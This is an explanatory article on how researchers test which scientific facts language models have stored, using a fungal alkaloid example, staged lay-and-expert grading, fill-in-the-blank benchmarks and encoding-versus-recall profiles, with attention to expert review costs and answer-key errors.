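# Testing What Scientific Facts Language Models Know, and Reducing the Expert Review It Takes

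## What it means for a model to know a scientific fact, and why checking is expensive

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one fragment at a time, using statistical patterns learned from a very large body of text. That text includes scientific papers, textbooks and encyclopedias, so models can answer many questions about compounds, genes, drugs and materials without looking anything up. Some of the answers are wrong, and in a specialised subject few readers can tell which ones. Testing is hard because a single right or wrong answer is weak evidence about what the model has stored, and the people who can mark the answers reliably are scarce and expensive.

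During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that the actual next fragment becomes slightly more probable. Facts get into the parameters as a by-product of predicting sentences that state them. *Facts in Stats* (2025) reviews experiments with invented facts, which found that models learn a fact through many small updates and forget it unless it turns up again. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) mixed 2,048 invented facts into training text at controlled rates. Models that had never seen a fact answered multiple-choice questions about it at around chance level, and accuracy rose with the number of exposures, quickly at first and then more slowly. But in a small English–Arabic model, reading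 a fact in one language was worth only 0.9% as much for answering in the other language as reading it in that other language.

A model can also store only a limited amount of knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites estimates of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so bigger models can hold more, and the facts they lack tend to be rare ones. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and scored each reference on whether it existed and fitted the topic. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model with a known size, scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million scholarly works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. This evidence is correlational and covers only references, but it is consistent with the controlled experiment with invented facts. Facts about entities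 that the training text rarely mentions are called *long-tail facts*, and they make up a large part of specialist science.

A model can also answer with search, where software runs a query and places the retrieved pages in the model's input. The score then depends on both what the parameters hold and what the search engine found, so *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tests memory and search separately. Claude Opus 4.5 got 30.6% on the memory questions and 73.2% on the search questions, while Gemini 3 Pro got 76.4% and 83.8%. The two question sets differ, so the gap does not cleanly measure what search adds, and newer models have since replaced both. Models can also answer some search-test questions from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 20.4 on BrowseComp, a benchmark for web-searching models, with the search tools switched off.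 Answers written with search still need checking. On the deliberately hard conversations of *HalluHard* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 produced false or unsupported content in about 60% of cases without search and in more than 30% with it.

### One fact about a fungus

*Aspergillus fumigatus*, a mould that can cause disease in humans, produces festuclavine, an ergot alkaloid. In *Large Language Models, scientific knowledge and factuality*, Wysocka, Wysocki and colleagues (2023) give this fact as an example of what a model would have to get right to be useful in antibiotic research. According to *Natural products in the predatory defence of the filamentous fungal pathogen*, the fungus then converts festuclavine into another alkaloid, fumigaclavine C, in three steps.

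*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between encoding a fact and recalling it. *Encoding* means that the fact is stored in the model's parameters, and the evidence for it is that the model can reproduce the fact in a context like its training text. A test might give the model a passage about the mould's alkaloids, cut off just before the word "festuclavine", and check whether it supplies the word. *Recall* means that the model produces an encoded fact when asked about it in other words or from another direction, for instance "Name a fungus that makes festuclavine." A fact counts as encoded if the model produces it once in a training-like context, but as known only if the model produces it for every phrasing and in both directions. The leading models tested had encoded 95–98% of a set of Wikipedia facts but could not recall 25–33% without intermediate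 reasoning.

*Inference* is a third way to reach the right answer. If a model has stored that *A. fumigatus* makes fumigaclavine C and that fumigaclavine C comes from festuclavine, it can work out that the mould makes festuclavine without having stored that fact. Inference also includes guessing from related facts.

The remaining terms describe the answer, regardless of how the model produced it. *Factuality* is agreement with the scientific literature, a curated database or another trusted source. *Specificity* is whether a true answer is as precise as the question requires. "Festuclavine comes from a fungus" is true but too general if the question asks for the species. A *hallucination* is a fluent statement that is factually wrong or made up, such as a confident claim that the bacterium *Streptomyces* produces festuclavine.

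A model that names *Aspergillus* as the source of festuclavine may have stored that fact, or it may simply name *Aspergillus* often. When Wysocka and colleagues asked BioGPT, an early biomedical model, about ten compounds, it named *Aspergillus* 45 times and was right 11 times. They attribute this habit to the large number of papers on that fungus. A model with this habit would get the genus right on a festuclavine question while knowing nothing about festuclavine. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) raises the same problem for attempts to identify when a model learns a fact, since other facts in the training text may be enough for an educated guess. It instead measures how accuracy changes with the number of times the model has encountered a fact in training.

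A wrong answer is just as ambiguous. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so a model that answers a question wrongly may get it right on another try. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) samples 50 answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct about the identifier of a biomedical term and counts the knowledge as latent if even one is correct. This rule is lenient, since one correct answer in 50 could sometimes be luck. But a test with only one try per question would have recorded most of the weakly known identifiers as missing.

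The *answer key*, the reference answers used to grade a test, may also be at fault. More than one fungus produces festuclavine. *Diversification of Ergot Alkaloids in Natural and Modified Fungi* (Robinson and Panaccione, 2015) lists *Penicillium commune*, a common contaminant of dairy products, and describes two *Claviceps* species, parasites of sorghum and maize, that make festuclavine as an intermediate in producing other alkaloids. It also calls *A. fumigatus* by another name, *Neosartorya fumigata*. Graders using a key that contains only "Aspergillus fumigatus" would mark all of these defensible answers wrong.

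### What counts as true

To grade an answer, someone has to compare it with a source. Research papers are the most direct source because they report the experiment itself, but each paper covers only the samples its authors had. Robinson and Panaccione describe isolates of *A. fumigatus* from around the world, some of which end their pathway at fumigaclavine C and others one step earlier, at fumigaclavine A. Two papers on this fungus could therefore disagree about where the pathway ends and both be correct. Species names also make checking difficult. Biologists have described more than 150,000 species of fungi and keep renaming them, and Wysocka and colleagues warn that synonyms and misused names in the literature are a problem even for a domain expert.

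Curated databases gather such findings in a form that software can search. Rutz, Sorokina and colleagues (2022), in *The LOTUS initiative for open knowledge management in natural products research*, built one that records which organism contains which compound and which paper reports it. They started with more than 2.5 million entries from over 40 existing resources, far too many to check by hand. They manually checked 420 entries, used what they learned to build automatic filters, and ended with more than 750,000 organism–compound pairs. When they manually checked 100 entries that had passed the filters, 97% were correct.

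That is a good result, but a sample of 100 is compatible with a true share of correct pairs anywhere from about 91% to 99%, and even a 3% error rate would leave over 20,000 wrong pairs. The checkers asked whether the cited paper reports the compound in the organism, so they would not catch a mistake in the paper itself. The database also has gaps. Rutz and colleagues point out that reviewers tend to favour new or biologically active compounds, and that database builders often concentrate on one class of compound or one group of organisms. A pair's absence from the database is therefore poor evidence that the organism does not make the compound.

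In some fields, experts write down what they agree on. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) uses clinical guidelines as its reference because they consist of separate recommendations, each with a class and a level of evidence, alongside numeric criteria for diagnosis and treatment. The levels show which recommendations have weaker evidence. Committees also revise their guidelines, so an answer that was right under one edition may be wrong under the next. The paper also counts a statement as a hallucination if no authoritative source supports it, and under this broader definition a model can hallucinate something true. Most long-tail facts, such as those about festuclavine, have no guideline to check them against.

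### Why it takes a specialist, and what one costs

Older models often produced broken grammar or text that wandered off the subject, which anyone could spot. Fluent text lacks these cues, so its errors are harder for a lay reader to notice. For example, BioGPT-large, a bigger version of BioGPT, wrote that chloromonilicin was a new antibiotic from a strain of *Streptomyces*, active against certain bacteria and fungi. Chloromonilicin actually comes from the fungus *Monilinia fructicola*, but the sentence reads like a microbiology abstract, and *Streptomyces* is a plausible source because many antibiotics come from it. Wysocka and colleagues concluded that catching such errors takes a vigilant expert, and that ChatGPT's answers, which were even more fluent, required both expertise and time-consuming checks against sources.

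Prices for this expertise vary widely. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), the front page of a commercial job board, gave a median of $50 an hour in early December 2026 across 3,262 advertised rates for all kinds of AI training work. Rates for specialists can be higher. AITraining.jobs' *Geophysics Expert* listing offered $80–$90 an hour for designing and reviewing tests of AI models, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys. Within law, medicine and finance, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* found a median of $300 an hour at the best-paying platform and $24 at the worst-paying one. These are advertised rates for training work in general, of which grading is only a part, and they don't measure how well the people hired can grade.

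Medical experts are among the most expensive reviewers. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for oncologists and budgets five minutes per item, so one verdict at the top rate costs about $42. At that price, having two oncologists grade a thousand answers would cost roughly $83,000, and the same cost would recur for each new model tested.

### Average accuracy and single verdicts

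Researchers therefore want to use less expert time "without losing accuracy", which can mean two things depending on the purpose of the review. Someone comparing models needs a good estimate of the share of each model's answers that are correct. A curator deciding which compound–fungus pairs to add to a database needs the right verdict on each pair.

A grader cheaper than an expert, such as a lay person or another language model, can accept a wrong answer (a *false acceptance*) or reject a correct one (a *false rejection*). If 700 of 1,000 answers are correct and the grader makes 60 errors of each kind, it still accepts 700 answers, so its estimate of the model's accuracy is exactly right. But 120 of its verdicts are wrong, and a curator who relies on them adds 60 false pairs to the database.

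When the two kinds of mistake do not cancel, the estimate has a *bias*, an error in the same direction every time. Smith and colleagues checked their automatic reference checker against 301 human ratings. It never accepted a fabricated reference, but it failed to confirm 17 that the human raters judged to be real. That is close to ideal for compiling a clean list of references, but it makes the estimated share of real references too low, at 45% compared with the human raters' 51%. Grading more references in the same way would not remove this bias.

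*Random error* shrinks as the expert grades more answers. If an expert grades 100 answers drawn at random from a model that is right 70% of the time, the result will usually be within about 9 points of the model's true accuracy. Halving that margin takes 400 answers. With 25 answers the margin is about 18 points, so the estimate is of little use for telling two good models apart, even though it is unbiased if the expert is right. Unell and colleagues make this point about small expert budgets, and their method gives up the guarantee of an unbiased estimate in exchange for a smaller total error. They treat separately the case where a user only has to decide whether a figure meets a fixed threshold. A rough estimate is enough for that unless the figure is close to the threshold, in which case the user may need a precise one.

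Grading more answers doesn't make the verdict on any one of them more reliable, but repeating the check on that answer can help. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, one run of an automated system found only 35.6–41.2% of the true hallucinations, even with written guidelines to check against. Combining the flags from three runs raised this to 71–80%, but it also combined their false alarms, and the system still missed at least a fifth of the hallucinations.

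## Expert grading in stages: the antibiotic discovery study

Wysocka and colleagues designed a framework to reduce the time experts spend on answers that anyone could reject. They released it in 2023 and published it in a journal in 2024. A *lay screener*, someone without training in the field, first discards answers that fail on language or relevance. The expert then judges whether the rest are true.

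Wysocka and colleagues present their framework as the first of its kind, which is right if they mean the sequence, in which a poor mark from a lay reader spares the experts from reading that answer. An earlier paper on medical questions, *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, also used both kinds of reader. Clinicians judged whether long answers agreed with the scientific consensus and whether they could cause harm, and people without medical training judged whether the answers were helpful. But the two groups worked in parallel, so clinicians still had to read answers that lay readers had marked poorly.

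### From grammar to species

The framework covers two tasks, writing a definition of a chemical compound and naming a fungus that produces it. The model's answers to both go through three steps, and an answer that fails a step goes no further.

The screener checks each answer for fluency, relevance to the prompt and coherence, which doesn't require knowing what the compound is. If the compound is festuclavine, an answer that repeats the name until it reaches the length limit fails on fluency. A fluent paragraph about antibiotics in general fails on relevance, and a definition that calls festuclavine a protein in one sentence and an alkaloid in the next fails on coherence.

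The expert then checks factuality. For the fungus task, the expert checks the name of the fungus first, and checks the full description only if the name is right. An answer may also describe the compound's chemistry or the microbes it kills, and verifying each of those statements can take a literature search. If the model has attributed festuclavine to the wrong organism, the relation is already false and the expert can skip those searches.

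The expert judges specificity last, and only for true answers. "Festuclavine is a fungal product" would pass the factual check but fail this one if the prompt called for more detail.

### The test and the scores

Wysocka and colleagues collected 246 compound–fungus pairs from two databases: Wikidata, a general database that anyone can edit and that hosts the LOTUS pairs, and ChEBI, a curated database of small molecules. They tested ten compounds on 11 models. Some models, such as BioGPT, were trained on biomedical papers, while others, such as Llama 2, ChatGPT and GPT-4, were general-purpose. Each model received 15 prompts per compound, four about the compound's definition and 11 about the fungus. That makes 1,650 answers, of which 440 are definitions and 1,210 are about fungi.

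The two best models got about half of the fungus answers right. GPT-4 named a correct fungus in 56 of its 110 answers and ChatGPT in 49. The other nine models did so in 144 of 990 answers, or about 15%. According to the abstract of the 2023 version, GPT-4 gave a factual definition for 70% of the compounds, and BioGPT-large, the best open model, did so for 30%.

The paper's tables are a better guide to its results than its summary sentences. GPT-4 named a fungus 77 times in the table and was wrong 21 times, but the text says it gives either a factual relation or no answer. There is a smaller mismatch for BioGPT, which habitually answered *Aspergillus*. That answer was right 11 times according to the text and 13 times according to an appendix table. Neither discrepancy changes the overall findings, but the first would matter to anyone who planned to trust GPT-4 whenever it named a fungus.

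In the journal version, Wysocka and colleagues conclude that the models are "not fit for purpose" as stores of biomedical facts in a zero-shot setting, where the prompt contains no worked examples. All 11 models date from 2023 or earlier and have long since been replaced by newer ones. *ChatT2* (2026), which describes a language-model agent for natural-product research, still calls the models' understanding of the field limited, but that remark in its introduction is no substitute for running the test again. The way the study divides work between screener and expert is of more lasting interest than the scores, because anyone who grades a current model has to make the same choice.

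### What the screening saved

Wysocka and colleagues report that screening reduced the number of answers reaching the expert by 33% in the definition task and by 46% in the fungus task. These percentages match the counts in the tables, where 295 of the 440 definitions and 650 of the 1,210 fungus answers passed the screen. The expert therefore had 945 answers to check instead of 1,650.

However, GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 each passed the definition screen 40 times out of 40, so screening their 120 definitions saved no expert review. All 145 rejections came from the other eight models, which failed 45% of the time. The 33% saving is therefore an average that depends on which models the study included.

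More recent evidence supports this. In *Systematic assessment of text summarization methods for biomedical literature*, eight experts rated summaries from four models on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written each one. An older specialised model, BigBird-Pegasus, scored 2.23 for fluency, while two small versions of Mistral, a general model, scored 4.86 and 4.90. With scores this close to the maximum, a fluency check would find almost nothing. Relevance was lower, at about 4.1 for both Mistral models, so a screener who looked only for missing or irrelevant content might still be useful. Summarising a paper is easier than recalling a fact from memory, but the prose should be similarly fluent in both tasks.

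The reported savings are also measured in answers, but the scarce resource is the expert's time, and an expert can reject gibberish quickly. Suppose that a broken answer takes 15 seconds and a readable one takes five minutes, the time that Unell and colleagues allow for an oncologist's verdict. The 145 rejected definitions would then have taken the expert 36 minutes, compared with nearly 25 hours for the 295 that passed, so removing a third of the answers would save about 2% of the expert's time. The same calculation gives about 4% for the fungus answers. The real savings are probably well below 33% and 46%, though they depend on how many of the rejected answers were obviously broken and how many were subtly incoherent, which would take longer to spot.

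Screening has a price too, since somebody has to read every answer. It pays only if

*s < q × t*

where *s* is the cost of screening one answer, *q* is the share of answers that the screen removes, and *t* is what the expert would have spent on each removed answer. With *q* at 33% and *t* at 15 seconds, the screener may use up to five seconds of expert-priced time per definition. A screener who earns a tenth of the expert's wage has 50 seconds, which is feasible. For ChatGPT's fungus answers, of which the screen removed 7 out of 110, the same screener has less than ten seconds. For the definitions from the three fluent models *q* is zero, so no screener is cheap enough.

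A model can now do this first reading for much less money than a person. RAND, the research organisation, reported in 2026 that its best model grader did about as well as a small pilot group of non-experts, for a tiny fraction of the time and money. These savings lower *s* but don't change *q*. Even a free screen is useless if it removes no answers, and it does harm if it rejects good ones.

One option is to screen outputs only where it helps. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *When to Screen, When to Bypass*, model this as a queueing problem in which AI systems produce outputs, a model grader can check them, and human reviewers must approve them before release. The best share to screen depends on whether the bottleneck is the reviewers or the workers who fix rejected outputs. Screening helps when reviewers are scarce, but when the workers making repairs are overstretched, false rejections add needless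 repairs and crowd out new work. In the paper's numerical experiments, screening some outputs and sending the rest straight to reviewers beat both always screening and never screening.

This is a mathematical model with simulations, and nobody repairs a rejected answer in a test of what a language model knows, but the idea of a bypass still applies. If the antibiotic study had sent the definitions from GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 straight to the expert, the screener would have read 320 definitions instead of 440, and the expert would have received the same 295. A trial of perhaps 20 answers from each model would usually show whether its output needs screening.

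### The fungus name first

Checking the name of the fungus before the rest of the answer reduced the expert's work much more on the fluent models. Of ChatGPT's 103 fungus answers that passed the screen, 49 named a correct fungus, so the expert had to check the full description only for those. Across all 11 models, the name check reduced the number of full checks from 650 to 249.

If the expert takes one minute to check the name and four to grade the rest of the answer, stopping whenever the name is wrong saves almost 27 hours across the 401 answers with wrong names. That is about half the time the expert would otherwise have spent on the fungus answers. Under the same assumptions, the screen for that task saved a little over two hours.

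Checking the name first also adds no work, because an expert who reads the whole answer has to check the fungus at some point anyway. A fluency screen, by contrast, requires another person to read the answer.

This suggests a rule for ordering checks. Suppose check A costs *a* per answer and rejects a share *p* of answers, check B costs *b* and rejects a share *r*, and the two reject answers independently. Running A first costs *a* + (1 − *p*)*b* per answer, and running B first costs *b* + (1 − *r*)*a*. A should therefore go first when its cost per rejection, *a*/*p*, is lower than B's, *b*/*r*. The cheaper check should go first only if it rejects enough answers. At half a minute per answer, screening ChatGPT's 110 fungus answers takes 55 minutes and removes seven, or about eight minutes per rejection. At one minute per answer, the name check on the remaining 103 removes 54, or about two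 minutes per rejection. Even if the screener's time costs only a third as much as the expert's, the name check should go first.

The screen may be unnecessary for the fungus task. Gibberish rarely contains the right species, and off-topic answers usually name no fungus, so the name check alone would catch nearly all of them. It would miss only the occasional incoherent answer that happens to mention the right organism.

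Stopping at the name has two drawbacks. It can miss correct chemistry in an answer that names the wrong fungus, which matters if the evaluator wants to know what else the model has stored. It also makes errors in the answer key matter more. If the key lists only one of the fungi that make festuclavine, a correct answer such as *Penicillium commune* is marked wrong without anyone reading the explanation that might have prompted a second look.

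Fluency screening and the name check save work by rejecting bad answers early, so the saving also shrinks as models get better. The name check rejected 52% of the fungi ChatGPT named but only 27% of those GPT-4 named, because GPT-4 was right more often when it gave a name. If a model gave the right name 95% of the time, the expert would still have to check 95 of every 100 answers in full.

When a model is accurate, automatically accepting correct answers saves more expert time than automatically rejecting wrong ones. A program could look up each named fungus in the LOTUS database and accept the name if it is paired with the compound there. If LOTUS contained all of GPT-4's 56 correct pairs, the expert would have only 21 names left to judge. The program shouldn't reject those names, because the database has gaps. A match also confirms only the pair, so any other claims in the answer would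 still need to be checked.

Delmas, Wysocka and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Antibiotic Discovery with Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs*, built a similar system for a different purpose. Their paper cites the staged framework and shares authors with it. Drug companies waste money when they rediscover known antibiotics, so the system searches the literature for earlier evidence of antibiotic activity and raises an alert when it finds some. It links organisms and chemicals in a *knowledge graph*, a database of entities and the relations between them, resolves synonyms and species names, and sorts the evidence into levels. They tried it on a private list of 73 candidates. The system does not grade language models, but a lookup of fungus names would need the same handling of synonyms to recognise *Neosartorya fumigata* as *Aspergillus fumigatus*.

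### No lay screener took part

The study's largest gap is that it did not test its best-known idea, having non-experts carry out one of the steps. Two domain experts carried out every step, so the 33% and 46% show how many answers an expert would remove based on language and relevance. The study does not show how many answers a lay person would remove, or whether they would be the same ones.

A screener does more harm by discarding a good answer than by passing a bad one. The expert will reject a bad answer that gets through, which wastes some time but doesn't change the score, but will never see a good answer that was discarded. A screener who wrongly discarded 10% of good answers would lower GPT-4's score from 56 correct fungi to about 50, and the drop would look like a weakness of the model. These mistakes could also distort comparisons between models, since those that use more technical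 language might lose more good answers.

Such mistakes are more likely on some criteria than on others. Lay readers can easily spot broken grammar. Coherence is harder to judge, because someone unfamiliar with the terms could mistake a coherent sentence about ergot alkaloids for nonsense, or a real contradiction for jargon. Judging relevance can also require some biology. If the prompt calls for a fungus, many lay readers would accept *Streptomyces* because they don't know it is a bacterium. That error is harmless, since the expert would catch it.

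The expert could quickly estimate how many good answers were screened out by reading a random sample of the rejects. If a sample of 60 contained no good answers, the true share among all the rejects would probably be below 5%. The study screened out 705 answers, so up to 35 good ones could still have been lost. That is not trivial compared with the 249 correct fungi, so a careful evaluator might want a larger sample.

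Some of GPT-4's answers were requests for more context rather than the name of a fungus. A relevance check can count such an answer as a failure, the same as gibberish, though for many purposes it is much better than a confident wrong name. How these answers are counted affects how the models compare. GPT-4 was right in 51% of all 110 answers and ChatGPT in 45%, but among the answers that reached the name check, GPT-4 was right in 73% and ChatGPT in 48%. The second comparison should matter more to a curator who can look up the missing answers elsewhere. A separate category for "did not answer" would have let readers make either comparison.

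Ten compounds are also very few. If GPT-4 defined seven of them correctly and BioGPT-large three, the most favourable case for GPT-4 is that it got the same three right and four more. But if two equally good models differed on four compounds, one of them would get all four right one time in eight, so even this case at best suggests that GPT-4 is better.

The 110 fungus answers per model are a smaller sample than they appear, because 11 prompts about one compound largely test the same fact. A standard correction divides the number of answers by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of answers per compound and *ρ* is the correlation between them. We can't calculate *ρ* from the paper's totals, but if it were 0.5, the 110 answers would be equivalent to about 18 independent ones. The margin of error on GPT-4's 51% would then be about 23 points instead of 9, far larger than its six-point lead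 over ChatGPT. The wide gap between these two models and most of the others is much less likely to be due to chance. Testing 110 compounds with one prompt each would have given a better estimate than testing ten compounds with 11 prompts each, though it would not have shown how much the wording matters.

Wysocka and colleagues say they mean the framework to guide manual review, not replace it. On that reading, any reduction in expert effort is secondary. The steps make two experts look for the same things in the same order and record where each answer failed. A reader can then tell a model that writes badly from one that writes well but gets the facts wrong, a difference that a single overall mark would hide. This benefit does not depend on having non-experts do the screening, and it remains when every answer is fluent. In the journal abstract, however, they also claim that dividing the tasks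 between non-experts and experts reduces the experts' effort, and the study's only evidence for this is screening done by the experts themselves.

### A later division of labour

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, come closer to showing what lay people pay attention to. They asked five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay users of such services to write criteria for judging a model's answers after reading only the prompt, then to revise them after seeing three answers. Five language models did the same.

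Lay users cared more about layout and plain language. In nutrition, they wrote no criteria about the safety of a diet, while the dietitians wrote an average of 1.2 before seeing any answers and 2.0 afterwards. In mathematics, lay users wrote none about whether the concepts or the mathematical language were correct. They did give some thought to accuracy, since in nutrition they wrote about as many criteria on dietary information as the dietitians did before seeing the answers. These results fit a division in which lay people judge the presentation and experts judge the facts. But the evidence is indirect because it concerns what people think to check. A lay screener with written instructions might do better or worse than these results suggest.

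The study also gives a reason to bring experts in earlier. Before the dietitians saw any answers, they wrote no criteria about formatting or whether the text was easy to understand. Afterwards they wrote an average of 1.4 criteria about formatting and 4.2 about ease of understanding. Seeing the answers had influenced their idea of a good one. Szymanski and colleagues therefore recommend that experts set the criteria before reading any output and return later, if the budget allows, to look for errors and omissions. Models can help with generic checks, such as whether the answer covers everything in the prompt, and lay users can comment on readability during ordinary product testing.

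In Wysocka and colleagues' framework, the expert comes last. This works for the fungus task because the compound–fungus pairs determine most of what counts as correct in advance. With definitions, the expert must judge how much detail is needed, for example to define festuclavine, and may begin to accept vagueness after reading 30 polished but vague definitions. Writing down the required level of detail beforehand would guard against this and take perhaps an hour of expert time.

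Szymanski and colleagues have not tried their workflow in practice, and they did not test whether any group's criteria make scores more reliable. Their study used 20 human participants and models from 2024, so it is more useful as a source of design ideas than as a measure of expert time saved. A direct test would have real lay screeners and experts review the same answers, record how long each person takes, and have the experts check a sample of the answers the screeners discarded.

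## Tests of what is stored in the model

In the antibiotic study, someone had to read every answer. An evaluator can avoid this by starting from a fact stated in a database or a source text. A program turns the fact into a prompt that calls for a short answer and compares the model's reply with the record. Experts may still help write the prompts and check the record, but they do so only once, however many models are tested.

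### Filling in the blank

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAMA, the test that started this line of work. Most of LAMA's facts are *triples* of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, born in, Florence). Databases such as Wikidata store facts in this form. For each relation, the researchers wrote a template such as "[S] was born in [O]". A program fills in the subject, leaves the object blank and ranks about 21,000 words by the probability the model assigns to each one in the blank. The model gets the fact right if the correct word ranks first.

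The festuclavine triple would become the prompt "*Aspergillus fumigatus* produces ___". LAMA could not have included it, because it required every answer to be a single token in the vocabulary of all the models tested, and a rare chemical name is split into several tokens.

BERT-large, a 2018 model trained to fill in hidden words, got 32.3% of the Wikidata facts right. Always giving the most common object for each relation would get 22.0%. BERT-large did far better than this rule on one-to-one relations, such as countries and their capitals (74.5% against 1.8%). It did only slightly better on many-to-many relations, where a subject can have several objects and an object several subjects (24.3% against 22.0%). The festuclavine example is many-to-many, since the mould makes several alkaloids and several fungi make festuclavine.

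Petroni and colleagues call their scores a lower bound on what a model knows, because a different template might have drawn out more facts. The wording can hide facts the model knows, but lucky guesses raise the score. Petroni and colleagues also found that BERT-large did better when the object was common in its training text, while the number of mentions of the subject made no such difference. A model that often guessed common answers would show the same pattern.

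*Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) altered the LAMA prompts to test how much their meaning affected the models' answers. The changes included adding "not" to the template and putting a misleading word in front, as in "Talk? Birds can ___". The paper's subtitle, *Birds Can Talk, But Cannot Fly*, gives examples of the resulting errors.

### The biomedical versions

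Sung, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models be Biomedical Knowledge Bases?*, built BioLAMA from 49,000 triples taken from Wikidata, the CTD (a database of how chemicals affect genes and diseases), and the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS, a large collection of medical vocabularies). Domain experts helped write the templates, such as "The standard treatment for patients with [X] is a drug such as [Y]". The researchers dropped triples whose subject contains the answer, such as one that pairs "iron deficiency" with "iron".

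The best model, Bio-LM, gave a correct first answer 7.3% of the time, even with prompts tuned on training examples. On the CTD facts it scored 3.0%, while always giving the most common object would have scored 11.1%. It also scored lower than this baseline on the UMLS facts, and higher only on the Wikidata facts.

Sung and colleagues then hid the subject from the models and found that the answers stayed much the same. Asked which protein a chemical makes more active, Bio-LM gave ESR1 as its first answer for the insecticide dieldrin, the dye indigo carmine and two other unrelated chemicals. BioGPT makes the same kind of error when it repeatedly names *Aspergillus*. Hiding the subject takes little work and is a useful check for newer models too, since an answer that doesn't change is probably a guess. Replacing the subject with a synonym gives results that are easier to misread. BERT's accuracy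 changed least in that test, but mainly because the subject had so little influence on its answers.

Databases also omit true answers. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2021) built a similar benchmark, MedLAMA, for *Rewire-then-Probe* and had a cell biologist rate a model's ten best answers to each of 15 queries. Only 13 of the 150 answers matched UMLS, but the biologist judged another 20 to be perfectly correct, which raised the score from 8.7% to 22%. UMLS is a poor answer key for judging a model if it misses more than half of the model's correct answers, as it did here, though the exact figure is uncertain because the test used only one expert and 15 queries.

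LAMA has the same problem on a smaller scale. For "Sodium sulfide consists of ___", the listed answer is sodium. BERT-large ranked "water" first and "sulfur", which is also right, second. LAMA removes other correct answers from the ranking before scoring, but only if its data include them.

BERT reads the text on both sides of a blank, but most current models write from left to right. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) warns that fill-in-the-blank tests can underestimate what left-to-right models recall. More recent tests tend to end the text just before the missing word or ask an ordinary question.

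### Ten tasks for each fact

A wrong answer on any of these tests could mean that the model lacks the fact or that the prompt didn't elicit it. Calderon and colleagues distinguish these cases with WikiProfile, a benchmark of 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. One is that Bobby Paterson was the bassist who helped form the Scottish band Love and Money.

Two tasks *prime* the model with the original text. In one, the model continues the paragraph from just before the bassist's name. In the other, a question about the bassist follows the same text. Four more tasks are questions without the paragraph. Two *direct* questions ask for the bassist in different words, and two *reverse* questions ask for the band. The remaining four tasks are multiple-choice versions of these questions.

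The model answers each task eight times. Another model then grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partly correct (right, but at a different level of detail) or "other", which includes refusals. The grade for a task is

*g = correct / (correct + incorrect)*

so three correct answers, one incorrect answer and four of the other kinds give 0.75. The model passes if *g* is above 0.5, which takes at least five correct answers if all eight count.

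A fact is encoded if the model passes at least one of the two priming tasks, and known if it passes all four questions. Many current models can write out intermediate text before they answer, which Calderon and colleagues call *thinking*. They switch it off when testing for encoding, because a model might use it to work out a fact that it has not stored. They test for knowledge both with and without it. The results place each fact in one of five profiles:

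- *Direct recall*: the fact is encoded, and the model knows it without thinking.
- *Recall with thinking*: the fact is encoded, but the model knows it only with thinking.
- *Recall failure*: the fact is encoded, but the model does not know it even with thinking.
- *Encoding failure*: the fact is not encoded, and the model does not know it even with thinking.
- *Inference without encoding*: the fact is not encoded, but the model knows it with thinking.

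Calderon and colleagues leave out facts that a model recalls without thinking but has not encoded. These made up less than 0.5% of the total and were probably due to chance or grading errors.

To profile the festuclavine fact, an evaluator could use a passage that breaks off at "*A. fumigatus* makes fumigaclavine C in three steps from ___". A direct question would be "Which alkaloid does *A. fumigatus* convert into fumigaclavine C in three steps?" Several fungi make festuclavine, so the reverse question would need more detail than "Which fungus makes festuclavine?" An evaluator could ask "Which disease-causing mould converts festuclavine into fumigaclavine C?"

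Suppose a model completes the passage correctly six times out of eight, so *g* is 0.75 and the fact is encoded. It scores 0.875 and 0.75 on the direct questions but 0.25 and 0.375 on the reverse ones, so it does not know the fact without thinking. If all four grades are above 0.5 with thinking, the profile is recall with thinking. If the reverse grades stay low, the profile is recall failure. A model that failed both priming tasks could still pass all four questions by reasoning from what it has stored about the alkaloid pathway, which would be inference without encoding. If it failed the questions too, the profile would be encoding failure.

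The grade can overstate how specific a model's answers are, because it excludes answers marked partly correct. If a model answers the reverse question with "a mould" six times and "*A. fumigatus*" twice, the grader may mark the six vague answers as partly correct, and the model then gets a perfect grade of 2/2. This hardly affects WikiProfile, where fewer than 5% of answers were partly correct or "other", and giving partly correct answers some credit changed the results little. Vague answers could be much more common in a test of species names, which would need a separate score for specificity.

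### Missing facts and facts out of reach

Calderon and colleagues profiled 13 models, and newer models have since surpassed all of them. The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for five of the 13.

| Profile | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | 72.2 | 61.6 | 56.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
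| Recall failure | 10.9 | 12.2 | 17.6 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Encoding failure | 1.6 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
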